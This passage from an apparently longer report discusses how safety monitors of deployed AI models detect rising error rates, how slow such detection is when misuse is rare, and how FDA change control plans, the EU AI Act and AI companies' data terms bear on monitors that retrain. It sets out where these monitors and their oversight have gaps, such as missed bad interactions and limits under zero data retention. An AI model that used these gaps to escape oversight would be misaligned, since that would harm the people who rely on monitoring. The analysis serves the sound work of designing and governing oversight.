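where $e_t$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, $\mu_0$ is the acceptable error rate, and $\lambda_t$ is a stake chosen before seeing the label. If the true error rate is no higher than $\mu_0$, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With $\mu_0 = 1\%$ and a stake of 5, each correct verdict multiplies the wealth by 0.95 and each mistake by 5.95, so two mistakes among the first dozen labels raise the alarm.

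This method is still slow when misuse is rare. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 interactions a day, ten of them bad, and normally misses one of the ten. Developers label 1,000 random interactions a day and bet on misses. If the monitor begins to miss all ten, even the best fixed stake needs about 21,000 labels on average to detect the change. Collecting them takes three weeks, during which the monitor misses about 210 bad interactions. That is far faster than the KS alarm could manage, but far too slow for anything catastrophic. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay of its method shrinks as the increase in error grows, so more damaging changes show up sooner.

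*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts when the monitor is wrong. This removes the wait for labels, but developers have to train the second model on old labeled cases, and it may be as wrong about the nurses as the monitor is. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a small number of true labels to correct a model's predictions about many unlabeled cases. The correction is limited by the quality of the labeled sample, which will usually contain no bad cases when misuse is rare.

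## Rules on AI systems that keep learning after release

The most detailed rules on AI that keeps learning after release cover medical devices. They don't apply to an overseer of a general chatbot or agent, but they are a useful precedent because regulators, like an overseer's developers, examine one version of a system that may change once it is in use. The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of AI, but it also excludes most such overseers, and its rules on continued learning do not apply yet. The most direct limits on an overseer of a general model come from its developer's promises to customers about their conversations.

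### Locked and adaptive devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. In a 2019 discussion paper, it wrote that the AI devices it had authorized so far were typically "locked" before sale. A locked algorithm, like a fixed overseer, always gives the same output for the same input, while an adaptive one changes as it learns from new data. A manufacturer could still retrain a locked device, but a change beyond the original authorization would probably need another review.

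In December 2022, Congress wrote into law an alternative called the predetermined change control plan. Under this plan, a company applying to sell a device also describes the changes it intends to make later and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes the new edition, issued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding and plans are optional, but a company with an authorized plan must follow it. If it doesn't, the device will generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

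### What a plan settles in advance

A plan has three parts. The first lists each intended change, how often it will happen, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The second is a protocol for making and testing the changes. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

| Part of the protocol | What the manufacturer settles in advance |
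|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label new data, and how it will keep test cases away from the people training the model |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or an observed drift |
| Performance evaluation | The measures, the statistical tests and the results a new version must reach |
| Updates | How it will install new versions, tell users about them and monitor them in use |

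Under such a plan, unlabeled data can start an update, but a test against known correct answers decides whether patients get the new version.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms while keeping its true positive rate within a fixed margin of the original's. A retrained version that stays within that margin can go into use. If the new version turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising that ability, because the plan included no test of it.

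The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous one and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each update were allowed to lose one percentage point relative to its predecessor, ten updates could lose ten points without failing a test. If a version fails for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

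The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will prevent people from maliciously adding or deleting data, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. It asks about reused test cases too, since a company's developers may gradually learn what is in them. Companies answer these questions in their applications, and the FDA sets no numerical limit on, for example, the contamination share.

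### Would the weekly jailbreak loop qualify?

The guidance doesn't forbid training on unlabeled data. If it applied to Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector, the developers could easily describe weekly retraining in a plan. They would have more trouble with the test, which requires a reference standard, the FDA's term for the most suitable way to establish the right answer for each case.

The FDA asks whether mistakes in the reference standard are independent of the device's mistakes or tend to coincide with them. If a detector's own verdicts were the standard, the two sets of mistakes would be identical and the detector would get a perfect score. Its developers would therefore need recent jailbreaks that people had labeled to test it, even if they trained it entirely on its own labels.

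They also couldn't change the source of the labels later. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan. The manufacturer needs to submit a new application, even though the plan included the retraining.

A strict plan suits a detector that has to keep improving at the same task, but it is a poor fit for an oversight method that has to keep covering new kinds of misuse. The FDA describes software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, which its manufacturer retrains to also detect collapsed lungs. The new function works as well as the old one, but it still requires a new application because it wasn't in the plan. By the same reasoning, Sangfor's update for gambling prompts might have needed a new application too.

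### Fully automatic updates

A plan may include updates that software makes without human review, which the FDA calls continuous learning. In the January 2025 webinar *Final Guidance*, FDA official Nicholas Petrick confirmed that the guidance covers devices that update this way and strongly encouraged manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before applying.

The FDA has committed to little beyond that. It says that it will consider plans with automatic updates, that they add complexity, and that "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of updates may help its review. It doesn't specify those boundaries, but one could be a cap on how far the model may move from its last tested version. None of the guidance's six examples involves a device that retrains itself.

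A manufacturer can automate the test if it has stored labeled cases. For an overseer, though, those cases would not measure its performance on questions from new users, such as the nurses, until somebody labeled some of those questions.

### An update to a lung scan reader

Fibresolve analyzes CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024 with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Some of them work for IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

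The plan allowed a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. IMVARIA trained it on data from the same patients as the original and combined the two models. If a patient's lung capacity is unknown, the software uses the original alone. The company then ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data. The plan required the new version's true positive rate and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) to be no more than 10 percentage points below the original's.

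The new version detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the original. It correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. The plausible range for the change in the true positive rate ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1. This is good evidence that the update did no serious harm, but it doesn't show that the new version is better. The company had also used these 300 patients to validate the original, so they were no longer a completely independent test.

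The company behind Fibresolve made one planned change to it, using old data, and tested the change before release. This supports using plans for controlled updates. It provides little evidence about devices that learn from the patients they are used on, because Fibresolve did not learn from deployment data.

The same test would be difficult to apply to an overseer. If one interaction in 10,000 is bad and developers label 1,000 random interactions a day, they would need more than two years to collect 83 bad ones, so they would have to rely on red teams and stored attacks. A margin of 10 points would also be too generous, because a monitor whose true positive rate fell from 90% to 80% would miss twice as many bad interactions and still pass.

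In June 2026, the FDA made similar conditions binding for one type of device, software that takes measurements from medical images. The rule, *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, requires test data independent of the training data, with enough cases from each important group of patients to measure performance for that group. For an overseer, the nurses would be one such group. Manufacturers must also publish a version history and explain how they will tell users about changes.

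### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, and two of those in Article 15 bear directly on continued learning. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs ("feedback loops"). Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

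Self-training is a feedback loop by design, because the model trains on labels it produced. Article 15 doesn't prohibit this, but a provider would have to show how it prevents wrong labels from reinforcing themselves. Including trusted data in every update and testing on separately labeled cases would be reasonable measures. The Article doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

Under Article 43, a provider must assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* compares this exception with the FDA's plans, but points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes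 must be.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) explains that manufacturers often sell devices with a model that never changes because a new assessment is costly. The reform would add change control plans to the EU's medical device rules, but only for changes a manufacturer can anticipate, and manufacturers of innovative devices often can't do so. Overseers have this problem to an unusual degree, because attackers try to do what developers didn't anticipate.

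None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into products already subject to EU safety rules. The stand-alone uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the products include medical devices and machinery, according to the National Law Review.

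The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include detecting jailbreaks on a general chatbot. An overseer inside a high-risk product, such as a tool for screening job applicants, would probably have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements as part of that product. The FDA's rules could cover an overseer inside an AI medical device, including one that uses generative AI. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not specify whether their safety classifiers may learn from deployment data.

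### What AI companies may do with conversations

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use consumers' chats to improve its models if they agree. If a chat is flagged for safety review, Anthropic may also use it to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules, even if the user has not agreed to the general use. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's consumer terms explicitly includes the same exception. Separate terms cover commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, which lets other companies' software use Anthropic's models.

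In the running example, this exception would let the developers train on the interactions the monitor flags. Once people had labeled those interactions, the next version of the monitor could learn to accept the many false positives. But the exception wouldn't cover the one bad interaction the monitor misses, unless it came up for review some other way. The developers could train on it only if the user had agreed, and people planning misuse have good reason to refuse. They can also use Claude's incognito chats, which Anthropic does not use to improve Claude.

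OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026) says this content helps improve the models' "general capabilities and safety". That phrase is broad enough to include safety classifiers, though it is less explicit than Anthropic's wording.

By contrast, OpenAI doesn't use inputs or outputs from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API to improve its models unless the customer chooses to share them. So if the nurses use a hospital's business account, the developers may be unable to train on the harmless questions that the monitor keeps flagging.

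Business traffic is still subject to oversight under this default. OpenAI may run any business data through automated classifiers and treats the resulting classifications as metadata, according to a copy of its enterprise privacy terms published by ConductAtlas. A drift alarm that needs only scores could in principle use such records, but retraining would require the conversations themselves. An older Anthropic statement, *Data input controls and audit*, provided for keeping safety classification scores from all products for seven years.

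OpenAI makes a stronger promise to some API customers, zero data retention, under which it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI explains that the safety systems compatible with this promise judge each interaction individually, although some serious risks may become visible only across several. The promise has therefore made oversight inductive for these customers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a preview of Private Safety Processing, which it says will strengthen safeguards across interactions without breaking the promise.

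OpenAI also reserves an exception to the promise. Under *Your data*, it can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the affected customers in writing. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it, but this does not in itself permit OpenAI to train on that content.
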